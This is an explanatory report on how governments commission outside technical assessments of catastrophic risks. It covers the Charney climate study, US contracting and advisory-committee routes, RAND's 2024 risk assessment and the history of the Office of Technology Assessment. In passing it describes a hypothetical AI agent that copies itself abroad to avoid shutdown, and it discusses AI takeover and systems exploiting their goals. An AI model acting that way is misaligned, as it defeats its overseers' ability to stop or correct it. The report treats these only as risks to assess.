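# How governments commission outside technical assessments of emerging catastrophic risks

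## What is an outside technical assessment, and why do governments ask for one?

An outside technical assessment is a study of a technical danger, requested by a government and carried out by people outside the office that requested it. A request from 1979 shows the usual course. Computer models were predicting that carbon dioxide from burning fuel would warm the planet. In May of that year Frank Press, science adviser to President Carter, asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private society that advises the US government, how certain those results were. The academy's president turned to Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who assembled eight other scientists. Their instructions were to identify the premises behind the predictions, to assess in numbers how adequate and how uncertain the knowledge was, and to summarize it concisely for policymakers.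 The nine met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July and consulted one another over the following weeks. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues concluded that a doubling of carbon dioxide would most probably warm the globe by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* counts this as the academies' first landmark report on climate.

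The commissioner is the office, legislature or official that requests and receives a study, in this case the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The performer is the firm, institute, committee or panel that does the work, here Charney's group. The terms of reference are the written statement of what the study must answer, by when and with what access. US academies call these the statement of task.

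The usefulness of an assessment depends a good deal on how narrowly someone defines the question. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy board above Charney's group, wrote in the foreword that a complete assessment would have to forecast fuel use, forests and the society of a generation not yet born. The group took on one part of that, which was how well anyone could project the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. Five days and some follow-up were enough for a useful answer, but would hardly have been enough for the complete assessment, which also required predictions about human society that the group said it was not competent to make.

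Some academy studies have no government sponsor. A private family fund paid for the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), so that study falls outside the definition.

### Tests, estimates, inquiries and rules

Several other kinds of official work resemble an outside assessment. One is the product test, which measures how a single product behaves under set conditions. CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department, runs such tests on artificial intelligence (AI) models. Test results can inform an assessment, but a model's score does not show how likely a disaster is or what would follow from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of research topics, covers system evaluations and the assessment of loss-of-control risk in separate sections. CAISI is also part of the government it informs. Its officials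 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

An outside technical assessment differs from an intelligence estimate, an accident inquiry and regulation. Government analysts write intelligence estimates, largely from secret sources, about what a foreign state or group can do and intends to do. Those methods help little in assessing the risk of a meltdown, because a reactor has no intentions. An accident inquiry works backwards from something that has already happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) makes this distinction when it separates commissions that study a policy problem from those that investigate an event, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Regulation is binding, whereas outside assessors only make recommendations to whoever takes the decision.

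The main forms differ in who asks and who writes.

| Form | Usual commissioner | Who writes the study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative agency | Committees of the legislature | Permanent staff with outside advisers | Office of Technology Assessment, which served the US Congress until 1995 |
| Standing expert panel | Defence and other agencies | A lasting group of scientists who take on new questions each year | JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists |
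| Academy committee | An agency, the White House or Congress | Experts whom the academy picks for one study | Charney's group |
| Contractor study | A single agency | Staff of a firm or research institute | Work by RAND and MITRE, non-profit bodies that run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) |
| Blue-ribbon commission | Congress or the president | Prominent people on a temporary panel, with staff | US commission on the threat of electromagnetic pulse attack |
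| Presidential advisory committee | The president | Outside members whom the president appoints | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) |
| International panel | Several governments jointly | Experts from many countries | International AI Safety Report |

A body's lifespan matters because JASON or a legislative agency is still available when the next question arises, whereas a commission disbands once it has reported. Congress nonetheless created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, though that total includes bodies that plan anniversaries. Their costs ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million. International panels are newer in AI and more cautious about giving advice. Over 100 experts wrote the second International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries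 and international organizations. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy, a legal blog, noted when it was published in February 2026.

### What is peculiar to emerging catastrophic risks

This report covers assessments of dangers that have little or no track record and could do enormous harm, rather than the studies governments also commission on subjects such as bridges and pensions. One such danger is AI loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers. The agent copies itself to rented machines in other countries and continues its task there, and the staff who shut down the original cannot find the copies. Published definitions differ widely on how severe and how lasting such an episode must be, which makes terms of reference harder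 to draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses graded levels of severity. At level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. According to the paper, loss of control is likely to emerge gradually, in which case there may be no single day from which an accident inquiry could start.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of millions of past crashes. Assessors have no such records for AI systems escaping control, so they rely on models, partial tests, analogies and judgement. Charney's group was in a similar position, because the warming it was assessing was not yet visible in the temperature record. The group compared the available models, noted that the more realistic ones gave between 2°C and 3.5°C of warming, and looked for any physical effect that might reduce this to almost nothing.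 They found none, though they thought the oceans might delay the warming by decades. They also set their margin of error wider than the spread of the models. This is a sensible approach when there are no statistics, but it requires models based on well-understood physics, and there is nothing comparable for AI.

The group also had unpublished results from the leading modellers, who worked for two US government agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. With AI, private developers hold many of the key facts, and an assessor without a right of access sees only what the developer chooses to show. Safety claims about AI systems still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

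Secrecy makes this worse. A frank study of an engineered pathogen might help someone build one, and commercial and military secrecy keeps other facts unpublished, so readers often cannot check the reasoning behind a conclusion. The testing centre, CAISSI, has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

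AI is also difficult to assess because it changes quickly. Charney's range for warming held up for about forty years because the physics of the atmosphere didn't change. The capabilities, limits and failure modes of AI systems change continuously, as the National Academies observed in their cybersecurity study, which they ran as a "rapid expert consultation". Some congressional commissions have had three years or more to finish, and an AI study on that schedule would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

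Errors in assessments of catastrophic risk are also hard to detect in time and correct. Engineers normally learn that an assessment was too optimistic when something breaks, and they fix both the machine and the method. With a catastrophe, the lesson may come too late to use. As Suomi wrote in 1979, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Errors in the other direction are hard to detect as well. If a government acts on an alarming study and no disaster follows, nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the precautions worked or the danger never existed.

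### Why governments go outside

The most obvious reason governments ask for an outside assessment is that officials do not know enough about the subject. The Congressional Research Service lists expertise first among the uses of a commission, and adds that a commission can work on one subject full time. Outsiders can also take up a problem that falls between the jurisdictions of several committees, propose unpopular measures that an elected politician would avoid, and give both parties findings that neither wrote. Baird (2026) argues along similar lines in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress is unprepared for AI, and that bipartisan commissions helped the country rethink the role of government after the Cold War and after 11 September.

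The same features also serve worse purposes. A legislator who votes for a commission can take credit for addressing a controversy without taking a position on it, and can blame the commission if its advice proves unpopular. Brookings describes this as the usual reason Congress creates commissions on the federal budget, since lawmakers want distance from changes that voters will dislike. Delay is another motive. In 1979 Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how governments use research, described a "tactical" model, which *Use of post-graduate students' research in evidence informed health policies* summarizes as citing research to put off a decision or deflect criticism. When a danger is emerging, delay can itself be harmful because the technology keeps developing while the panel works.

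A commissioner may also want support for a decision already made. In 2025 the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, chose five authors, all known for dissenting from mainstream climate science, to review the effects of greenhouse gases. Their report, written in about four months, argued that warming appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe. On the day the department released it, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency announced a plan to rescind the finding that underlies federal regulation of greenhouse gases. Wright said that nobody had told the authors what to write. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees by failing to hold open meetings or include a balance of viewpoints. The choice of authors and the timing suggest that the review was probably meant to support a decision already made, but this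 is an inference, since commissioners rarely write down such motives and may have several for a single request.

### Two ways to judge the result

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, asked why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They identified three qualities. Advice is salient if it bears on a choice its audience faces and arrives while they can still use it. It is credible if the audience believes it meets scientific and technical standards. It is legitimate if the audience thinks the process behind it was unbiased and fair to the different parties' values and concerns. All three are judgements by particular people, so physicists may find a study credible while the firms it covers consider it illegitimate.

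Their main claim is that several audiences must each find enough of every quality in the advice, and that a surplus of one quality does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that were of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored it. Participants from developing countries challenged the early work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change because it involved too few scientists from their part of the world. Strengthening one quality can also weaken another. If officials help to frame the questions, the study is more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders are more likely to suspect political interference.

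Cash and colleagues restated the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drawing on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. The cases in the earlier paper concern water, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasts, which limits how far the argument applies to catastrophic risks. Drought forecasters build credibility as users see which forecasts come true, but nobody can build such a record on catastrophes that have not occurred. Audiences must then judge by what Cash and colleagues call proxies: who took part, which organization was in charge, and whether the process looked scientific. An assessment's credibility therefore depends heavily on who is chosen to perform it.

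Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, interviewed more than seventy policymakers and concluded that these three qualities mainly reflect the concerns of scientists. A reply, *What use is CRELE?* (2017), concedes that the framework is flawed but defends its priorities and argues that it should not be judged on interviews alone. That last point seems right, because what officials find convenient is only part of what makes advice good. The three qualities are best used as a checklist, and a study that meets all of them may still change nothing.

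To judge whether an assessment changed anything, it helps to distinguish three kinds of use, which *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* traces to Weiss and later scholars. Direct use, which researchers usually call instrumental, means applying findings to a specific decision. The clearest American case concerns military bases rather than catastrophic risks. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, commissions listed bases to close, and each list the president approved took effect unless Congress rejected all of it. Conceptual use means a change in how officials understand a problem. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a position already held for other reasons.

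Some kinds of use are easier to detect than others. Direct use tends to leave documents behind. Conceptual use is indirect but still potentially measurable, according to *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for tracing how research affects policy, while symbolic use is hard to measure because officials may not admit to it or even notice it. Researchers do sometimes detect symbolic use. *Reframing knowledge translation for health policy in Kenya* records policymakers using evidence to defend decisions already made. Charney's study had conceptual influence, since its estimate set the terms in which scientists and officials discussed warming for decades. Judged only by a count of laws, the study failed, since no government cut emissions because of it.

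## By what legal and contractual routes is a study commissioned?

Charney's study began with a request from the president's science adviser, but an agency needs a legal instrument before it can pay for advice or convene people to give it. In the United States, an agency can buy a study, pay the National Academies to run one, or set up its own committee, and Congress can create a commission by law. The route largely determines who controls the question, the choice of authors and the release of the report.

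### Buying a study

Officials usually buy a study through competition. They write a statement of work, publish it, score the bids and sign a contract with the winner, who supplies the experts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchasing. Its research chapter, *FAR Part 35* (2025), also provides for a "broad agency announcement", in which the agency names a subject and bidders propose the work. This suits an emerging risk better than a fixed specification, because officials often don't know enough to write one.

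Competition is slow, and sometimes there is only one credible bidder. The agency can then make a sole-source award, called a direct award in the United Kingdom, by negotiating with a single performer and recording why no other would do. The danger is that officials can pick a performer whose answer they can guess. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, a public body must normally publish a transparency notice before it signs, naming the supplier and the legal ground, so that rivals can object. European Union tenders are often divided into lots, each with its own contract. A small institute that knows one subject can bid for that lot alone, though somebody then has to combine the separate studies.

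An agency with a continuing need for analysis can sponsor a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The FFRDC holds one long contract, and the agency commissions each study through a task order under it, without a new competition. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, as it stood before a rewrite begun in 2025, gives an FFRDC more access to government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor has, including sensitive and proprietary material. This access is useful for assessing secret or proprietary technology. In exchange, the FFRDC must be objective and independent, have no organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. The regulation limits the sponsoring agreement to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review for up to another five. A university affiliated research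 center (UARC) does similar work for the Defense Department from inside a university.

*Federal Research Centers* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes how the Department of Homeland Security orders a study from a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The office that wants the study first writes a proposal. A program office in the department's Science and Technology Directorate then checks that the work is appropriate for an FFRDC and certifies it. A program manager sends the package to a procurement office, which issues the order, and the FFRDC delivers its report to the office that requested it. GAO counted 732 such orders between September 2014 and February 2023. In 2022 the department gave RAND a five-year, $495 million contract, without competition, to continue running its Homeland Security Operational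 Analysis Center.

Individual orders are much smaller. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists RAND's contract as paying costs plus a fixed fee, with a limit of $10 million per order. An order for the Federal Protective Service is worth up to $1.8 million over 18 months, and one for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is worth up to $9.2 million over 28 months.

The government is now rewriting these rules. Model text from 2025 moved the FFRDC provisions into a new subpart, whose headings closely match the old ones. In June 2026 the council that maintains the regulation proposed the first four of 12 rules that will together revise all of it, according to a law firm's alert, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) explains that one proposal would end agencies' duty to announce significant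 awards publicly. Agencies would still have to post awards on the government's contracting website, so outsiders could find out about a new study but might have to search for it.

### Committees and commissions

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies when the executive branch seeks advice from a group that includes outsiders. To create a committee on their own authority, agency heads must consult the General Services Administration, formally declare that the committee is in the public interest and publish a notice. They must then file a charter giving its objectives, expected costs and number of meetings before the committee can meet. Under U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), members must be fairly balanced in their points of view, and meetings must be open unless the president or the agency head gives written reasons for closing part of one. A committee expires after two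 years unless someone renews it or a statute sets another term. The law exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt others on security grounds.

These rules protect the public from hidden influence on the agency more than they protect the committee from the agency. Officials write the charter and choose the members. A federal officer must call or approve every meeting and attend it, and can adjourn it at will. The officer must also approve the agenda, unless the committee advises the president.

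Advisory committees are cheap and easy to abolish. Members typically receive about $200 a day or only their travel costs, and one Agriculture Department committee spent $81,000 in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. After an executive order of February 2025, the Trump administration ended about 160 of roughly 1,000 committees in one fiscal year, up from an average of 39 since 1997. It ended almost a third of them against the recommendation of the agencies they advised. It created six new ones, compared with the usual 47.

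Other counts differ because they cover different agencies and periods. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 150 terminations at science agencies in 2025. The White House called the dissolved committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective." Some of the remaining committees have become less open. The Department of Health and Human Services held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, down from an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years, according to a *Nature* analysis republished as Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

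Courts enforce the law, but slowly. The January 2026 ruling against the Energy Department's climate group came months after the group's report was published. The health secretary dismissed the members of a vaccine panel in June 2025, and another judge temporarily halted the secretary's new appointments in March 2026, finding that they probably violated the requirement of balance.

A commission created by statute is harder for an agency to remove. Congress writes the question and the deadline into law and specifies who appoints the members, usually its own leaders, the president or both. If the commission advises the executive branch, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies except where the founding statute provides otherwise. The statute can also give the commission access to agency records and sometimes the power to compel testimony. An agency can still leave a committee without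 members, even if it doesn't abolish it. Bloomberg Law found about a dozen Homeland Security boards with no members.

### A National Academies study from request to release

The National Academies sought relief from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), and in 1997 Congress excluded their committees from it and set separate rules for them in a new section 15, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1998). That section is now 5 U.S.C. § 1014. An agency may not use an Academy committee's advice if any agency managed or controlled the committee, or if the Academy did not make the required disclosures. A sponsoring agency could therefore pay for advice that it is not allowed to use.

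A study begins with the statement of task. According to the National Academies, Academy staff and board members work out the questions, duration and cost with the sponsor, and a committee of the Academies' governing board must approve the statement, work plan and budget. The sponsor therefore has real influence over the question, but is not supposed to influence the study after that.

The Academy then picks the committee. It publishes names and short biographies and asks candidates about conflicts of interest. The National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* describes a 20-day comment period, during which the appointments are provisional. The committee's meetings to gather information from outsiders are open unless they would disclose legally protected material. The members deliberate in private, and the Academy publishes brief summaries of those sessions.

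The finished draft goes to outside experts whose names the committee does not know. They check that the draft covers the whole statement of task and nothing beyond it, and that the evidence supports each conclusion. A monitor judges whether the committee has dealt with the reviewers' comments, and the Academies' peer review office signs off. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, the sponsor cannot receive the report until that office has signed off. The Academy must then publish the report and, afterwards, the reviewers' names. If the Academy decides that the text would reveal protected material, such as classified information, it publishes a shortened version.

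This is probably the strongest protection on any US route, but it may not suit every catastrophic risk. The same principles rule out projects that would require value judgements and work "for which an evidence base is insufficient". Read strictly, the evidence condition could exclude unprecedented dangers, which may be where governments most need advice.

### The routes compared

No route has a standard price, so the figures below are examples. Where a cell mentions the contract, officials and the performer can negotiate the point.

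| Route | Who writes the terms of reference | Who picks the experts | Who may edit or withhold the report | Access to secret or company data | Cost and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive contract | Agency, or bidders within a subject it names | Winning bidder | Agency usually controls release, unless the contract grants a right to publish | As the contract allows | Set by the winning bid |
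| Sole-source award | Agency, often in talks with the performer | Performer | As above | As the contract allows | Negotiated |
| FFRDC or UARC task order | Sponsoring office | The centre's managers | Sponsor usually has a say in release | For FFRDCs, wider than for ordinary contractors (Federal Acquisition Regulation) | Two RAND orders: up to $1.8 million over 18 months and up to $9.2 million over 28 months (HigherGov) |
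| National Academies agreement | Academy and sponsor together | Academy, with public comment | Academy, which may withhold only legally protected material | What agencies and companies agree to share | Agreed before the study starts |
| FACA committee | Agency or president, in the charter, or Congress | Usually the agency or president | Committee writes its advice; agency controls most agendas | At the agency's discretion | $81,000 in a year for one committee (Bloomberg Law); two years, renewable (U.S. Code) |
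| Commission created by statute | Congress | Usually congressional leaders, the president or both | Commission, apart from classified passages | As the statute grants | Several hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million, and sometimes three years or more (Congressional Research Service) |
| UK direct award | Public body | Supplier | As the contract provides | As the contract allows | Negotiated |
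| EU tender in lots | Contracting authority, for each lot | Winner of each lot | As the contract provides | As the contract allows | Set separately for each lot |

### From the 2022 Act to RAND's assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 shows how a question can change between Congress and the organization that studies it. *Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have used an interagency committee. The final Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government. It defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale."

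The law, as codified in the U.S. Code, required a report to Congress within a year, by 23 December 2023, and another every ten years. Each report must give expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also include a comprehensive list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years. The Secretary had to consult experts, but these provisions did not require the department to hire an outside organisation. It chose to do so, and its Science and Technology Directorate paid for a task order to RAND's centre.

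The resulting study, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND assigned two researchers to AI. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the study came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline for reporting to Congress.

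The team searched research databases by keyword and synthesized what they found. For each hazard, they asked how it could unfold, what the consequences would be, how good the evidence was and what could reduce the risk. They gave figures where the evidence allowed. A supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years, and an asteroid about 3 kilometres across strikes about once every 10 million years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 percent. The team judged that global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably grow further over the next decade.

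RAND declined to make probabilities the centre of its report. It argued that the evidence on new or poorly understood dangers was too thin, and that structured methods of questioning experts would not fix this. It also thought that putting six such different processes on one scale would obscure more than it clarified. Both reasons are respectable, but Congress had asked for an expert estimate of cumulative risk, and RAND's own list of the activities it undertook includes no such estimate. The Act's qualifier, "where reasonably feasible and credible", applies to estimates for individual threats, not to the total.

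Willis and colleagues concluded that the main danger of AI was that it could amplify other risks, especially those that depend on human decisions. A malicious actor might use AI to help design a pathogen, or a badly specified system might give false warning of a nuclear attack. They described systems that exploit flaws in the goals they are given, fail in unfamiliar conditions, can be deliberately manipulated, or make errors that people cannot easily detect or correct. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", by which they meant that analysts cannot agree on the right models or probabilities. They reported surveys of AI researchers in which the median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5 percent in 2016 and 2022, and 2 percent in a similar survey in 2019, but treated these figures as a record of opinion.

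Their conclusion on AI takeover was firmer. They wrote that its likelihood over a century was unknowable, but that there was "no compelling evidence" that it could occur within 30 years, and that accounts of how it would become a catastrophe were still thought exercises. They warn elsewhere that low confidence does not mean low probability, though a hurried reader could take the finding for a low estimate. They also searched only unclassified, nonsensitive literature, and so did not use the special access that an FFRDC has. The finding therefore describes the published evidence available in 2024, before large advances in AI. The Act does not require a new report until December 2033, an interval better suited to slowly changing risks such as supervolcanoes than to AI.

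RAND's recommendations included regular risk assessment, federally funded research and more international dialogue. For AI, the options it listed included testing and monitoring systems in use, keeping the ability to roll them back, and pausing development until safety protocols exist. It treated response and recovery as inapplicable to AI because the possible pathways were too uncertain, which left FEMA with little to plan from. The Act also called for catastrophe annexes to federal emergency plans and for a national exercise, but public evidence of either is hard to find. RAND's contract to run the centre ends on 23 March 2027, according to GovCon Wire, so the department may have to choose again who will do the work well before the next report is due.

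### Clauses that protect independence, and clauses that weaken it

A right to publish is probably a performer's most valuable protection, because a sponsor who can't suppress a report has less reason to press for changes. Section 15 nearly guarantees this right to the Academies, which also refuse agreements that would impede their standards. RAND's assessment is marked "Approved for public release", which implies that somebody could have withheld approval. Its disclaimer that the results do not necessarily reflect official opinion helps both sides, since the department does not have to defend every sentence and so has less reason to edit the report.

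Funding can weaken a study's independence even when the sponsor doesn't edit the text. A fixed fee helps, because the contractor earns the same whatever it finds. But federal contracts normally let the government terminate for convenience, which means it can stop the work without alleging fault. In February 2025 the department terminated another RAND order under the same contract, on climate, moving its end date from 31 March 2026 to 7 February 2025. GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026) found that the department will not achieve all the savings it claimed from such terminations. RAND's findings may have played no part in the decision to end the climate order. But a centre that depends on one sponsor for hundreds of millions of dollars will still notice which subjects lose their funding, and the sponsor decides every five years whether to keep the centre.

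A commissioner that wants candid advice can give up some control over the study in the contract. It can commit the whole budget at the start, limit its review of the draft to factual errors and classified material, and set a date after which the contractor may publish without permission. Officials have to agree to these terms before they know whether the findings will be welcome.

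## How did the Office of Technology Assessment work, and why was it closed?

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a permanent office of its own, with control divided equally between the two parties. This structure was meant to protect a whole series of studies from their sponsor, as a contract can protect a single study. Most proposals for new technology came from executive agencies, whose officials also supplied the expert testimony in favour of them. "We in the Congress are constantly outmanned and outgunned," Representative Charles Mosher said in the debate. The act required OTA to provide "early indications" of the likely benefits and harms of technology, so emerging dangers were part of its job from the start.

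### How OTA produced a study

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies, appointed its director and approved its full assessments. These rules are still in force because Congress never repealed the act that created OTA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The chair of a committee could request a study independently or on behalf of its senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also request one, as could the director after consulting the board. Other members of Congress could not request one on their own. Executive agencies had to give OTA the information it requested, and the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote.

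OTA's own employees managed the studies. Congress capped the staff at 130 in fiscal year 1978 and at 143 from 1985, so OTA hired contractors for subjects its employees did not know well. Contractors often joined early enough to help define the question, which sometimes changed the scope of the work and raised its cost. In 1979 a Senate subcommittee chair complained about these cost overruns.

OTA also appointed an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties for each of its major studies. Panel members criticized the work but did not have to agree with it or with each other, and the published report carried a note that serving on the panel did not imply endorsement. This let OTA consult people with opposing views without giving any of them a veto. A National Academies committee, by contrast, generally tries to reach a consensus, which carries more weight but can hide disagreements.

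The finished report set out options, with arguments for and against each, and did not recommend one. Jon Peha, an engineering professor whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, argued that many members of Congress don't want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of their choices. Richard Sclove, a critic of OTA's methods, replied that leaving out a recommendation made the analysis look more objective than it was, since somebody had to decide which options and effects to study. His criticism applies to any assessment, but when a report openly recommends something, readers can at least see its authors' position.

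OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full study usually took 18 months to two years, according to press reports from the time, though nobody seems to have kept exact figures.

### Lie detectors, missile defence and weapons proliferation

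In February 1983 the House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA whether polygraph (lie detector) tests could accurately tell truth from deception. The Reagan administration wanted to let agencies require the tests in leak investigations, and the Defense Department wanted to use them to screen people with access to highly classified information. The committee's Democratic chair and its senior Republican both backed the request. OTA brought in Leonard Saxe, a Boston University psychologist, as lead author. The advisory panel included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official and academic researchers who disagreed about the test.

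For the Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), Saxe's team compared studies of real criminal cases with studies of simulated crimes and surveyed federal agencies about their polygraph use. They concluded that no single figure could describe the polygraph's accuracy. They found meaningful evidence only for investigations of specific crimes, and they qualified even that finding. Only four studies bore directly on screening employees, and none tested the uses the administration had proposed.

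A 1980 intelligence community survey rated the polygraph the most productive method of background investigation. OTA answered that the survey measured usefulness rather than accuracy. An applicant may confess because he believes the machine works, which makes the test useful even if it cannot detect lies.

The review took about nine months, and its main finding has held up. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences also questioned the use of polygraphs for screening, and in October 2006 the Energy Department stopped using them to screen applicants and employees unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007). Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors in 1988, but exempted government agencies, whose use of polygraphs OTA had been asked about. It is hard to say how much OTA's review contributed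 to these changes.

The missile defence studies were much more contentious. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), called "Star Wars" by its critics, a plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote a background paper for OTA in 1984 on using lasers and other directed-energy weapons in space. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the paper, and kept it in print after they commended it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence. It reported that experts from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the SDI office had questioned the paper's technical accuracy, and it accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme.

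In a longer 1985 report, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote that it had tried to clarify the debate, not resolve it. Congress then passed a law requiring a third study, on whether the missile defence system proposed under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was technically feasible, whether it could survive an attack and whether anyone could write its software. The advisory panel included executives from defence contractors, weapons laboratory scientists and the computer scientist David Parnas, a prominent critic of SDI. The SDI organization's chief scientist attended as an observer. OTA also held workshops on software and on likely Soviet responses.

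The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) reached a more qualified conclusion about missile defense than either supporters or opponents wanted. On optimistic assumptions, the United States might be able to deploy a first version of the system between 1995 and 2000, which could destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of attacking Soviet warheads. Soviet anti-satellite weapons could severely weaken it. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had not seriously studied what would happen if both countries had such systems in space, a situation in which each might gain by striking first.

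Software was perhaps the hardest problem, because nobody could test it realistically before a nuclear war. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, whose headline was blunter than the report, said OTA thought the system might well "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was actually used. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* argued that engineers could divide the software into smaller problems by decentralizing the system. The programs would then be easier to write, but engineers still couldn't realistically test how they worked together under attack.

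OTA delivered the classified version in August 1987 and then spent months negotiating over what it could publish. The Defense Department refused to clear the last three chapters, which dealt with Soviet countermeasures, one of the main subjects Congress had asked about. OTA printed the chapters' tables of contents and summarized their conclusions, but despite its legal mandate and access to secrets, it could not show the public its reasoning. It complained that the decision "stifles rational public debate".

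The report gave sceptics in Congress a detailed technical case. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Catastrophic Failure* treated the report as the latest sign that outsiders thought less of the project the more closely they examined it. The United States never deployed the system, but OTA's influence on that outcome is hard to isolate because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

A 1993 OTA study examined the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It considered policies to obstruct proliferation, such as export controls, as well as penalties for states that sought the weapons, rewards for restraint, and security arrangements that would give states less reason to want them. Export controls could delay a determined state but not stop it indefinitely. The study is hard to connect to any particular decision, so its influence was probably on how people thought about proliferation.

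### The strategy of neutrality

OTA took years to establish its neutrality. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over, the board's Republican vice chair had quit and Congress had cut its budget. Board members had their own aides working inside the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). The next director drew up a list of priority topics, which Congress disliked, and soon left. Gibbons took over in 1979 and kept OTA out of partisan fights, while the board stopped involving itself in hiring and panel selection.

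The political scientist Bruce Bimber described OTA's approach as a strategy of neutrality. OTA answered to both parties, so it avoided endorsing legislation, which could have given one of them a reason to attack it. The strategy worked well for a time. By 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, two think tanks with different political leanings, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

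Neutrality left OTA with few enemies, but also few members of Congress who would fight for it. The historian Gregory Kunkle warned in 1995 that by dodging controversy OTA "risks becoming invisible". OTA also had a less formal role in making policy than the other congressional agencies, as Bimber observed in a passage quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of most bills that leave committee, whereas no procedure required an OTA report.

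### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 on a promise to shrink the government, and Congress's own budget was an obvious place to start. The following year they ended OTA's funding, apart from $3.6 million to close it down. OTA cost less than one percent of the congressional budget (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*), so closing it saved very little, but it let the new majority show that it had abolished an entire agency. Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved the remaining work to the Congressional Research Service. The House voted for a transfer, but the Senate appropriations committee objected that it would harm the research service, and it did not become law.

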